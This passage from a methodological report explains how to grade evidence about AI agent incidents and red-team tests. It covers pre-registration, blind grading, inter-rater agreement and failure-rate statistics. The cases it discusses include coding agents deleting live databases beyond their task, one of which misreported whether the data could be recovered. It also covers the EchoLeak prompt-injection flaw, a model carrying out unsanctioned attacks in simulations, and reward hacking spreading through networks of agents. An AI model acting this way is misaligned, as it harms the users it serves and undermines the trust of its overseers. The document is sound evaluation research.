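Graders need a procedure for settling disputes and a way to report those that remain unsettled. Navaie proposes that contested decisions to withhold dangerous research material go to a second committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision. Two graders who disagree could similarly refer the case to a third. Kumar and colleagues instead marked 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable and calculated how much those records could change the results. Among events in which the agent acted, 33 per cent involved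 realized harm, but that figure could range from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how the debatable cases were resolved.

A cut-off date prevents graders from stopping when the evidence suits them. In the planned analysis, graders should list the results they will publish regardless of outcome, and they should label any other results as exploratory.

Finally, readers need a way to check that the rules came before the results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail during long tasks, dated its plans and recorded a hash of the design and main analysis code before any outcomes existed. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character produces a different string. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged but not when it was written, so graders should post the hash on a site that records the date.

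Not every claim needs this much work. Navaie would ask people doing early exploratory work only to label conjectures, record uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims meant to steer research would need a pre-registration or analysis plan, and the strictest requirements would apply to claims used to justify deploying a system or making a governance decision.

### A registered study and its departures from the plan

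*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows what registration can and cannot do in a large study. It tested whether a model's scores on safety tests change when the model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work, for instance by giving it tools or splitting up its tasks. The registered plan contained four hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring rules and 29 analytic choices. It also set a margin of two percentage points, within which Gringras would treat two safety rates as equivalent.

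The study scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user.

| Set-up | Safe responses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.9% | |
| One agent that reasons and can call tools | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| An agent with a second agent as critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Question split among several workers | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

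The two small drops were statistically significant. Without a registered margin, one writer could have reported that scaffolds make models less safe, and another could have called the same drops negligible. Because Gringras had set the margin beforehand, both results had to count as equivalent to using the model alone.

Gringras also had to report failed predictions. Of four predictions about particular tests, the data confirmed only one, that a critic would reduce sycophancy. Gringras had also predicted that scaffolds would leave truthfulness unchanged, but splitting the question cut it from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent.

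A public log lists nine departures from the study's registered plan, four of which Gringras later corrected. The other five include a different main statistical method, a sixth model and a configuration error that halved the planned length limit for scaffolded responses. The plan also contained a mistake. Its sycophancy questions actually asked for facts about AI, so Gringras added proper ones in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison.

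In the most instructive departure from the registered plan, an earlier version of the paper scored responses with a program that detected refusals from keywords, instead of the planned AI judge. After returning to the registered method, Gringras found that the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One apparent rate of information leakage fell from 39.3 to 4.4 per cent under the AI judge.

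The 7.3-point fall in scores is a credible measurement, but registration could not show why it happened. Much of the fall may reflect how the scaffold presented the test rather than how safe the models were. When the scaffold split the questions, the workers usually did not see the multiple-choice options. In a follow-up with five models, restoring those options recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none for the fifth.

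A plan is also useful only if someone compares it with the finished work. *IatroBench* (2026), a study of what language models leave out when they answer medical questions, includes a table comparing each registered test with the one the researchers ran. They had promised to revise a scoring prompt if its results agreed too poorly with physicians' judgements. The table shows that they never checked this agreement, because they had compared the physicians' scores with those of a different automated judge instead.

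### Trying draft rules on known cases

Before registering rules, graders should try them on cases they already know. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this with eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. The criteria called for escalation in five incidents, an alert in two and no response in three. These criteria concern urgency rather than evidence, but graders can test their own rules in the same way.

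The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign. Other cases caused trouble:

- **Deepfakes.** Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. One image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so the criteria caught the problem only when the assessors treated the images as a group.
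- **Psychological harm.** OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There was no single event to assess, and nobody could say for an individual conversation whether the harm would have happened without the AI.
- **An exposed database.** Researchers found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in an unprotected database belonging to a platform for agents. The harm that had occurred was fairly low, but exploitation could have been severe. Only a separate criterion for near misses caught this case.

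The severity scale had a further problem. Gomez and colleagues say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified for escalation on severity, which requires Level 4. Yet they report that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions. The assessors seem to have used their own judgement to fill a gap in the written rule. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk.

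A similar trial improves the deletion claim. The Replit agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, so graders could argue about whether this was "a routine task". The claim is clearer if it says that the agent deleted data "that its task did not require it to delete". In the television season case, the agent erased files on a server, so the graders have to choose between a claim about databases and a broader claim about business data. They can then invent variations, such as an employee approving the command without reading it.

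Graders shaped the rules around these cases, so they can show that the rules work only by testing them on incidents they have not yet seen.

### Codebooks and blind grading

People sometimes confuse pre-registration with two other good practices, keeping a versioned codebook and refining categories while comparing cases. A versioned codebook defines each label and records which edition of the definitions the graders used. It makes grading more consistent, but the graders may have written it after seeing the cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between agents and their users, split and merged its categories while comparing incidents and ended with 12 types of failure. This is a sensible way to discover categories, but anyone who wants to test a claim with them should now fix them and apply them to new incidents.

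Blind grading means hiding information that could influence the grader. Gringras removed signs of the model and scaffold from responses before the AI judge scored them. In the Agent Incident Registry, by contrast, the second reviewer could see the first person's labels. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed, because the second reviewer might simply have accepted those labels. Navaie had a second coder score three papers independently. The coders gave the same score in 83 per cent of 24 comparisons, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

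Blinding graders and registering the rules in advance are separate precautions, and it is best to take both. But famous incidents are hard to disguise. Anyone who follows the news will recognize a report about a database that disappeared in nine seconds, even with the company's name removed.

### Incidents that graders already know

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template must confirm that they have not yet begun collecting data. Nobody grading the April deletion can confirm the equivalent. A grader who knows that the data came back can write a rule about temporary losses that gives this incident whatever grade they prefer, then publish the rule with a genuine time stamp. Registration is therefore much weaker protection for past incidents than for a test that nobody has run.

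Medical reviewers face the same difficulty, since the studies they want to combine already exist. They still register their plans in a database called PROSPERO, because they have to choose which studies to include and which outcomes to analyse. Vaccaro uses this example to defend registration where reanalysis is easy.

Registration can still fix how graders treat future incidents. Graders who write a rule in December 2026 cannot tailor it to a deletion that happens in March 2027. They should list the incidents they knew about when they wrote the rules and publish separate grades for those incidents and for later ones. If the known incidents earn a high grade and the later ones do not, readers have reason to suspect that the graders fitted the rules to the incidents they knew about, though the later ones may have had less press coverage.

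Researchers could also try many rules in private and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro addresses this by requiring a history of all pilot work, including how many versions the researchers tried. They could still lie about this, but the lie would be in a public record that others can check.

### When the rules go out of date

The strongest practical objection to fixed rules is that AI changes too fast for them. For example, a registration might accept a company's system logs as confirmation of an incident, but six months later many agents might have permission to edit those logs. Keeping the rule would mean trusting records that the agent could have altered, but changing it could let graders quietly downgrade an incident they dislike.

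They can avoid both problems by publishing a dated amendment that explains the change and grading each affected incident under both the old and new rules. For example, an incident might be "confirmed" under version 1 and "reported" under version 2. Readers can then see that the grade changed because of the new rules and not because of new evidence. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* did something similar on a small scale when it corrected time stamps in its code comments and froze the files again on the same day, before collecting any data.

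Grading everything twice takes work, and after several amendments a full set of grades would be hard to read. The graders could then show only the grades under the original and current rules and archive the rest. They should also set a review date at the start, so that they don't reconsider the rules only when they dislike a result.

### A sample registration

This invented registration covers the claim about losing data or the use of it. A claim about permanent loss would need its own.

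| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, 14 December 2026. The graders post this file and its hash on a public site that records the date. |
| Claim | A coding agent with permission to change a production database deletes live data that its task did not require it to delete. No human approves the deletion, and a business loses the data or the use of it. |
| Definitions | "Live data" means records on which the business is running at the time. Any interruption counts as loss of use. If an employee approves the command without reading it, the incident does not count. |
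| Known cases | Replit, July 2025; the database deletion of April 2026; the television season of October 2026. The graders tried two drafts on these cases. They replaced "during a routine task" and limited the claim to databases. |
| Admissible sources | Statements by the business, the agent's supplier, a court or a regulator; system logs; press reports that name the business or the agent; red-team reports that describe the set-up and number of runs; written reports of tabletop exercises. Social media posts and incident databases serve only as leads. Reports that repeat one account count as one source. |
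| Grade: confirmed loss | One incident meets every part of the claim. The business confirms it, and so does a source that does not rely on the business, such as its hosting provider or logs that the agent could not edit. |
| Grade: reported loss | One incident meets every part of the claim according to an admissible source, but lacks that confirmation. |
| Grade: demonstrated | No incident qualifies. In a red-team test, an agent with these permissions deleted records from a copy of a database without needing to or having human approval. |
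| Grade: assumed | Only tabletop exercises or arguments support the claim. |
| Reasons to raise the grade | New evidence meets the conditions for a higher grade. Further reports that repeat the same account do not. |
| Reasons to lower the grade | A source withdraws its account, or evidence shows that a person ordered the deletion. Tests without deletions do not lower the grade, because the claim does not say how often deletions happen. |
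| Disputes | Two graders work without seeing each other's grades. If they disagree, a third decides without knowing who gave which grade. All three publish their reasons. If the evidence fits two grades equally well, the lower one applies. Anyone can submit a correction publicly. |
| Cut-off date | The graders use sources published by 30 June 2027. |
| Planned analysis | The graders publish one grade from the known cases and another from incidents that become public after 14 December 2026. They report how often the first two graders agreed. They do not estimate how common deletions are. |
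| Changes and checks | Each amendment has a date and a reason, and the graders publish grades under both versions. They review the rules on 31 March 2027. After the cut-off date they publish a table of what they planned and what they did. |

Under these rules, the April 2026 deletion would receive the grade "reported loss" if the press accounts establish that nobody approved the command. The grade would rise to "confirmed loss" if the company and its hosting provider independently confirmed the account. The television season would receive no grade under this claim, however good the evidence, because the agent did not delete it from a database.

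## Grading reports of real incidents

Once the rules are fixed, graders can save time by checking each incident report in a set order, because a report that fails an early check may not need the later ones. They should ask whether there is a source they can open and quote, whether the event happened, whether the agent acted or a person acted on its output, whether there was an attacker, whether a real party suffered a consequence, and whether they have already recorded the same event. The Agent Incident Registry is a useful model because it has a published rule for almost every check.

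### Finding a source and testing it

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. They quarantined leads without a retrievable page and a supporting quotation, and 52 were in quarantine when they froze the catalogue on 5 September 2026. Agent Incident Registry's curators tell contributors in *Submit an incident* that a failed lead is "quarantined, not quietly dropped". This practice is worth copying because a court may later publish a document that supports the lead, and because readers can see how much the sourcing rule leaves out.

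Where possible, the registry cites a source close to the event, such as the supplier, the researcher who found the flaw, a court or a regulator. It marks a record as medium confidence if only a secondary report can be found. Of the 487 records, 30 are medium confidence and the other 457 are high confidence.

Even a high-confidence record can be wrong. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation proves that a source made a claim but doesn't validate every detail. Graders therefore have to ask who was in a position to know, what that person stood to gain, and whether the second source relies on the first. The number of reports is a poor guide to a record's accuracy. For example, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists 34 reports of one espionage campaign, in which a group apparently linked to the Chinese state used the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic, the agent's own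 developer, disclosed the campaign.

Automated summaries can add errors. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news and uses AI to write its entries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although the customer got the data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the entry on the April 2026 deletion, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Wicho reported that the loss was temporary. Graders can use such entries to find sources, but should then read the sources.

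### Who acted, and was there an attacker?

A claim that agents delete data without approval needs a record in which the agent itself acted, for example by running a command, rather than one in which an employee ran a command the agent suggested. Kumar and colleagues found that the agent acted in 380 records and that a person acted on its output in 36. In another 69 the AI system was the target, and in two someone only elicited a response from it.

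Software that fetches something automatically is harder to classify. Under the registry's rules, an automatic fetch counts as the agent acting if the system makes the consequential request without a human choice in between.

The next check is whether an attacker was involved. None of the registry's 92 safety failures involved one. Whether there was an attacker affects what a company should do next, since a filter against malicious emails cannot stop an agent from misreading a routine task. It also affects which tests are relevant. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake.

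### Did a real party suffer a consequence?

Kumar and colleagues mark harm as realized only if a real party experienced the consequence. The Agent Incident Registry's website defines it more narrowly, requiring that the party suffered "because of an AI agent". The paper records the cause in a separate field. A grader who copies the rule should choose one version, because some records would qualify under the paper's definition but not the website's.

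Other collections separate incidents from tests less strictly. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its compilers' own evaluations of AI models and 24 from public sources. The compilers believe most of the public cases happened in real use. Combining the two kinds of case is reasonable for studying how agents misbehave, but a grader cannot treat the word "incident" in the title as evidence that anyone was harmed.

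Reports often omit facts that a grader wants, and the grader should record those facts as unknown rather than guess. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source does not establish whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues leave the field unknown, and do not treat missing information as evidence that no safeguard existed. Similarly, if no article about a deletion mentions an employee approving it, the grader should enter "approval unknown" rather than "no approval".

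A record counts as realized only if it has documented harm, so the remaining records can include cases in which someone was harmed and nobody found out. "No known harm" is therefore a safer description of those records than "no harm".

### Is it the same event?

Several outlets usually report the same event, so to find duplicates, Kumar and colleagues looked for candidates with the same identifier, source or quotation, the same supplier and date, or similar titles. A curator reviewed every suggested match. Merging 115 duplicates reduced the 602 candidates to 487 records.

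A campaign gets one record even if it involves hundreds of malicious files or victims. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm. Each record has a permanent number. When the curators merge two records, the old number becomes an alias, so earlier citations still work.

Reports of separate but similar events can also look like duplicates. A coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, and another did so in April 2026. The first case involved Replit's agent and SaaStr, a business community, and the second involved Cursor and PocketOS, a rental-management company.

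Catalogues differ in how they treat repeated incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, its editors group "variants" (cases with the same causes, harms and AI system) under the first one reported. If Replit's agent had deleted a second customer's database in the same way, the AI Incident Database might have listed one incident where the registry would have listed two. A grader who wants to know whether a failure has recurred should therefore read the entries as well as count them.

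### Replit and EchoLeak

The table applies these checks to the Replit deletion and to EchoLeak, the name of the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier.

| Check | Replit | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Posts by the customer and Replit's chief executive | Microsoft's advisory and the researchers' account |
| Did it happen? | Both parties say the agent deleted data | Microsoft acknowledged the flaw and fixed it |
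| Who acted? | The agent, during a task the user had given it | The assistant, while answering a user |
| Was there an attacker? | No | Only researchers playing the part |
| Did a real party suffer? | Yes, the customer lost the use of the data for a time | No known case |
| Is it one event? | One event, with five reports in the AI Incident Database | One vulnerability; an attack on a customer could be a separate record |
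| Outcome | Realized harm | Demonstrated capability |

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he also promised a refund and an investigation. His admission is good evidence because a supplier has little reason to invent a failure of its own product. However, Masad's post opens by mentioning Lemkin's, and he may have been relying on it, whereas Replit's own logs would settle the matter.

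The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He later posted that the restoration had worked, according to LatestLY. The label "realized harm" still fits because Lemkin temporarily lost the data and had to recover it. But the case does not support a claim of permanent loss, so Kumar and colleagues' description of "real data loss" needs the word "temporary".

It is also unclear whether SaaStr's business depended on the records in the database. Fortune describes Lemkin's project as an experiment but the database as live. The sample registration in the previous section covers only records that a running business depends on, so a grader using it would have to find this out.

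Fortune also reported that the agent admitted to panicking. This should carry almost no weight as evidence of why it acted as it did. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for anything it has done, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The commands in the logs are evidence of what it did.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as a "real-world" exploit in its title. This is a fair description of the target, since the researchers defeated the defences of a commercial product. But it can mislead, because the paper also reports that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild and that private disclosure prevented harm. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Matsuoka describes the attack as a controlled research chain.

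Severity scores can mislead in the same way. In the vulnerability record republished by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". The scores measure how much damage an attack could do, so even a score of 10 would not show that an attack had taken place.

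The evidence that nobody exploited EchoLeak has limits. CISA made its entry only three days after the flaw became public. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft runs the service and can see more than anyone else, but it has a reputation to protect. Victims might not have noticed an attack, because it required no click. A careful entry would read "demonstrated; no exploitation known to the supplier".

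### Demonstrations that affected real parties

The registry contains 285 records that became public through responsible disclosure or research demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues mark only five of these as realized harm, and describe those five classifications as narrow judgements about individual records. The table lists the five from strongest case to weakest, in this report's assessment.

| Record | Route to disclosure | Who acted | Consequence that Kumar and colleagues give |
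|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-2026-0036 | Responsible disclosure | The agent | Someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package |
| AIR-2025-0010 | Responsible disclosure | The agent | Copilot returned private code and working secrets |
| AIR-2026-0018 | Research demonstration | The agent | Attacker-controlled code ran on 16 users' machines without their consent |
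| AIR-2025-0012 | Research demonstration | The AI system was the target | 11,908 credentials worked, and the affected companies replaced or revoked keys |
| AIR-2024-0014 | Research demonstration | People acted on the output | A package had more than 30,000 genuine downloads, and companies used it in their code repositories |

AIR-2026-0036 is the clearest case. Somebody used a release token, which is a credential for publishing software, to publish a version that the owner had not authorised. The owner had lost control of a release, whether or not the new version damaged anyone's computer.

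The second record apparently concerns research by the security company Lasso, which found that Copilot could return code from repositories that were no longer public. Lasso reported extracting more than 20,000 repositories and over 300 private keys and other secrets, some of which gave access to company systems. This was a breach of confidentiality, because the researchers read material belonging to real organisations that had not agreed to share it. However, it does not show that all 16,290 organisations described as "affected" in the AI Incident Database lost money or customers.

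AIR-2026-0018 appears to be an experiment by Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who published an add-on for the open-source assistant Clawdbot. According to The Stack, developers in seven countries downloaded it. 404 Media reported that when they used it, they saw a message that someone had harmlessly compromised their machine. The damage was slight, but running code on people's computers without their consent is a real consequence. The outcome field records that consequence, while its severity belongs in another field.

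The fourth label is harder to defend because it is unclear what the AI contributed. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reported a scan of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models. The affected companies had to replace keys, but a security researcher told CPO Magazine that websites had published those keys. Anyone could have found them even if nobody had trained a model. This record seems to meet the paper's definition of realized harm but not the website's.

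In the fifth case, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that AI models kept recommending a software package that did not exist, so he uploaded an empty one under that name. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reported that the package had over 30,000 genuine downloads in three months and that the Chinese company Alibaba had included it in its installation instructions. The AI Incident Database lists 15,000 downloads and counts the event as harm, although it was an experiment. The package did nothing, and *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says it is unclear whether AI suggestions led to the downloads. Since this record is good evidence that a malicious package could have spread widely but weak evidence that anyone suffered, "demonstrated" would be a better label than "harm".

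Two graders could accept these facts and still disagree about the last two records. A codebook can prevent this by stating whether exposure to a danger or the cost of a precaution counts as a consequence, and how much the AI system must have contributed.

### Evidence that only a developer can see

Many attempts to misuse AI are never reported in the news because only the company that runs the model can see them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic summarised what each account had done, then matched the behaviour to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods that computer attackers use. This gave 13,873 observations.

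The report passes the first check because anyone can open and quote it, but the other checks are harder to pass. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, and Guru and colleagues anonymised the data so that nobody can identify the people involved. The agent's role also varies. In 560 accounts, the user sought help developing malicious software, which somebody would still have to deploy, whereas Claude Code carried out commands itself in the espionage campaign mentioned earlier.

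Guru and colleagues give each of the 832 accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the "observed or potential impact". They add these components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly even when nobody has identified a victim. This makes sense for a security team that wants to catch malicious software before anyone uses it, but a high score doesn't establish that harm occurred, and 832 accounts doesn't mean 832 victims. The number of incidents may also differ, because an attacker can open several accounts and one account can be used in several attacks.

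The sample was not random either. Guru and colleagues selected it from a larger number of banned accounts, choosing those with enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the growing share of higher-risk accounts.

Outsiders can still check several things:

- **The arithmetic.** Guru and colleagues report that 54 accounts used the model to move between machines inside a network, and that these had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Those figures imply that the 54 scored about 10.3 points more than the rest, close to the published gap of 10.5.
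- **The wording.** Readers can check whether a claim about attacks rests on evidence of attacks or only on requests for help.
- **Traces elsewhere.** Victims, hosting companies, police and other AI developers may have seen the same campaign.
- **A confidential sample.** Anthropic could let an independent assessor grade some of the accounts again without publishing them.

The telecommunications company Verizon, a partner of Anthropic, included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. This is not an independent check, because Anthropic supplied the analysis.

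Anthropic also has an interest in how readers see the findings, because admitting that criminals use its product is embarrassing, while showing that it catches them is good publicity. A suitable grade would be "misuse reported by the developer; harm unknown in most cases". Evidence of this grade is strong enough to support the claim that attackers seek help from AI with many kinds of task, but it gives almost no support to the claim that these accounts harmed a given number of people.

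### Measuring agreement between graders

Even clear rules leave room for judgement, and the way to find out how much is to have two people grade the same records without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they decide whether each of 100 records involved realized harm, with these invented results:

| | Second grader: realized | Second grader: not realized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader: realized** | 30 | 8 | 38 |
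| **First grader: not realized** | 7 | 55 | 62 |
| **Total** | 37 | 63 | 100 |

They agree on 85 records, but they would have agreed on many even if they had labelled at random in the same proportions. The chance that both would choose "realized" is 0.38 × 0.37, or about 14 per cent, and the chance that both would choose "not realized" is 0.62 × 0.63, or about 39 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore about 53 per cent.

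Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the graders could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 100 records, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.83.

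The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each grader marked only five of the 100 records as realized and they agreed on 92 overall, there would be just one record that both marked as realized. Raw agreement would be higher than before, but kappa would fall to about 0.16. Graders should therefore publish the full table along with kappa, separately for each field.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, tested their scheme for classifying AI security incidents by having three authors label five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that coders shared divided by the number of different labels they used. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. The overall agreement is encouraging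 for such an open-ended task, but five incidents are very few, and the Jaccard index does not correct for agreement by chance.

Bieringer and colleagues also tried ChatGPT, whose agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones, and anyone who uses a model to grade should measure its agreement again. For example, MIT's incident tracker applies a language-model classifier to reports from the AI Incident Database, so users should check a sample of its labels against the reports before relying on them.

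Kumar and colleagues report no figure for agreement between reviewers of the registry, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels. According to the registry's website, a rule engine also classifies records before a curator reviews them. Two reviewers who started from the engine's classifications might agree only because neither changed them.

An independent check would be especially valuable because Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest in choosing and coding incidents. The company may benefit if incidents look numerous and harmful. There is no sign that the researchers inflated the labels, and their decision to keep demonstrations separate from harm works against their employer's interest. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running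 when they froze the catalogue. In the meantime, two outsiders could grade a random sample of 100 records from the quoted sources, without seeing the registry's labels, and publish every disagreement.

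## Grading red-team results

Unlike most incident reports, a red-team test gives graders a known set-up and the number of times the testers ran the agent. A test that produces a failure proves that a named system failed under stated conditions. The invented deletion test from the first section, with 12 deletions in 200 runs, shows that one agent can delete live data, but not how often agents do so at real companies. If a failure requires an attacker, the test also doesn't show whether anyone will attempt the attack.

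What a red-team result shows depends on the conditions of the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested whether OpenAI's model would attack off-limits systems when told only to complete a hacking evaluation. Agents had recently done this to real targets. In the test, another AI simulated everything the model did, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence of what the model attempts without those filters, but a claim about the product customers use would need a test with them on.

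### What to record before grading

Graders need six details about a test, shown here with entries for the invented deletion test.

| Detail | Entry for the deletion test | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, settings and dates of the runs | Readers apply the result to a model that nobody tested |
| Tools and permissions | Can read, change and delete tables in a copy of the database; no internet access | Companies cannot tell whether their own set-up is similar |
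| Safeguards | Human approval off for 200 runs, then on for 200 | A failure of the unprotected model passes for a failure of the product |
| Attempts allowed | One cleanup job per run; no attacker | Results from one attempt and from a hundred look comparable |
| Who judged success | A program compared the tables before and after each run | Doubtful cases disappear into the total |
| Whether others can repeat it | Instructions, dummy records, starting state and logs are public | Readers have to take the result on trust |

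Tool access can change what a test measures. When NIST, the US standards agency, analyzed older models' transcripts from 40 hacking puzzles, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Anyone who saw only the scores would have credited the models with hacking skill they had not shown.

Grading is easy when a program can check the result, such as whether a database table still exists, but many failures are less clear-cut. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective at spotting cheating in unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds shortcuts into the tasks that a program can detect when an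 agent takes them. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, though an agent might still cheat in other ways.

Testers should also say what they counted as a success. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* distinguishes attacks that change a model's response, attacks that change an agent's goal, plan or chosen action, and attacks that cause a verifiable change in a system. If an agent writes "I will now delete the table" but lacks permission to delete it, the attack has succeeded only in the first two ways. Researchers may report any of these as an "attack success rate", but only the last would support the claim that agents delete live data.

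The same review explains why others may not be able to repeat a test from a published prompt alone. An agent with the same model and instructions can behave differently if its memory or the responses from its tools have changed. Published code lets others inspect a test, but it does not mean anyone has successfully repeated it.

### The arithmetic of test results

The deletion test had a failure rate of 6 per cent (12 of 200 runs). With so few runs, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be from about 3 to 10 per cent.

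A test with no failures leaves a range as well. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent cleanup jobs without deleting anything it should have kept. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of the bound. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But if a company plans a million similar runs, this test cannot rule out about 10,000 deletions.

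| Independent runs, no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million similar runs | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost zero |

An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated enough times. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

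Real attempts are seldom independent, as a public contest in November 2026 shows. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December as a public record of safety tests, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. At that rate, 11 independent attempts would give anyone a 27 per cent chance of at least one success. The contestants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26 per cent, succeeded at all. Many probably gave up early, and the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, so skill and persistence must have varied greatly. The 2.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a particular attacker could do.

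Similar tests carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for this problem, which arises when testers write hundreds of prompts by rewording a few templates:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of tests per template, and ρ measures how similar results from the same template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 300 tests come from 12 templates and ρ is 0.1, the effective number of tests is 300 / 3.4, or about 88. The upper bound after a clean result then rises from 1 per cent to roughly 2 or 3 per cent, depending on the correction method.

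Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each adapted to the last, as one trial. A second independent trial requires either a different person starting from the beginning or the same person starting again without using what the first campaign revealed.

Kaur also found a published example in which the unit is unclear. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

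A failure rate measured on agents working alone would not predict the pattern of failures among connected agents, and quite possibly not the total number. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 pre-registered experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. A company that runs a million connected agents could therefore see long quiet periods and then many failures at once.

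### Three conditions for a wider claim

To move from a test result to a claim about ordinary use, Kaur argues, an evaluation has to meet three conditions:

- **Statistical sufficiency:** there are enough tests to detect a difference that matters for safety.
- **Distributional validity:** the test inputs represent what the system will encounter in use.
- **Structural generalization:** good behaviour extends beyond the particular examples in the test, so the system has not merely learned to pass it.

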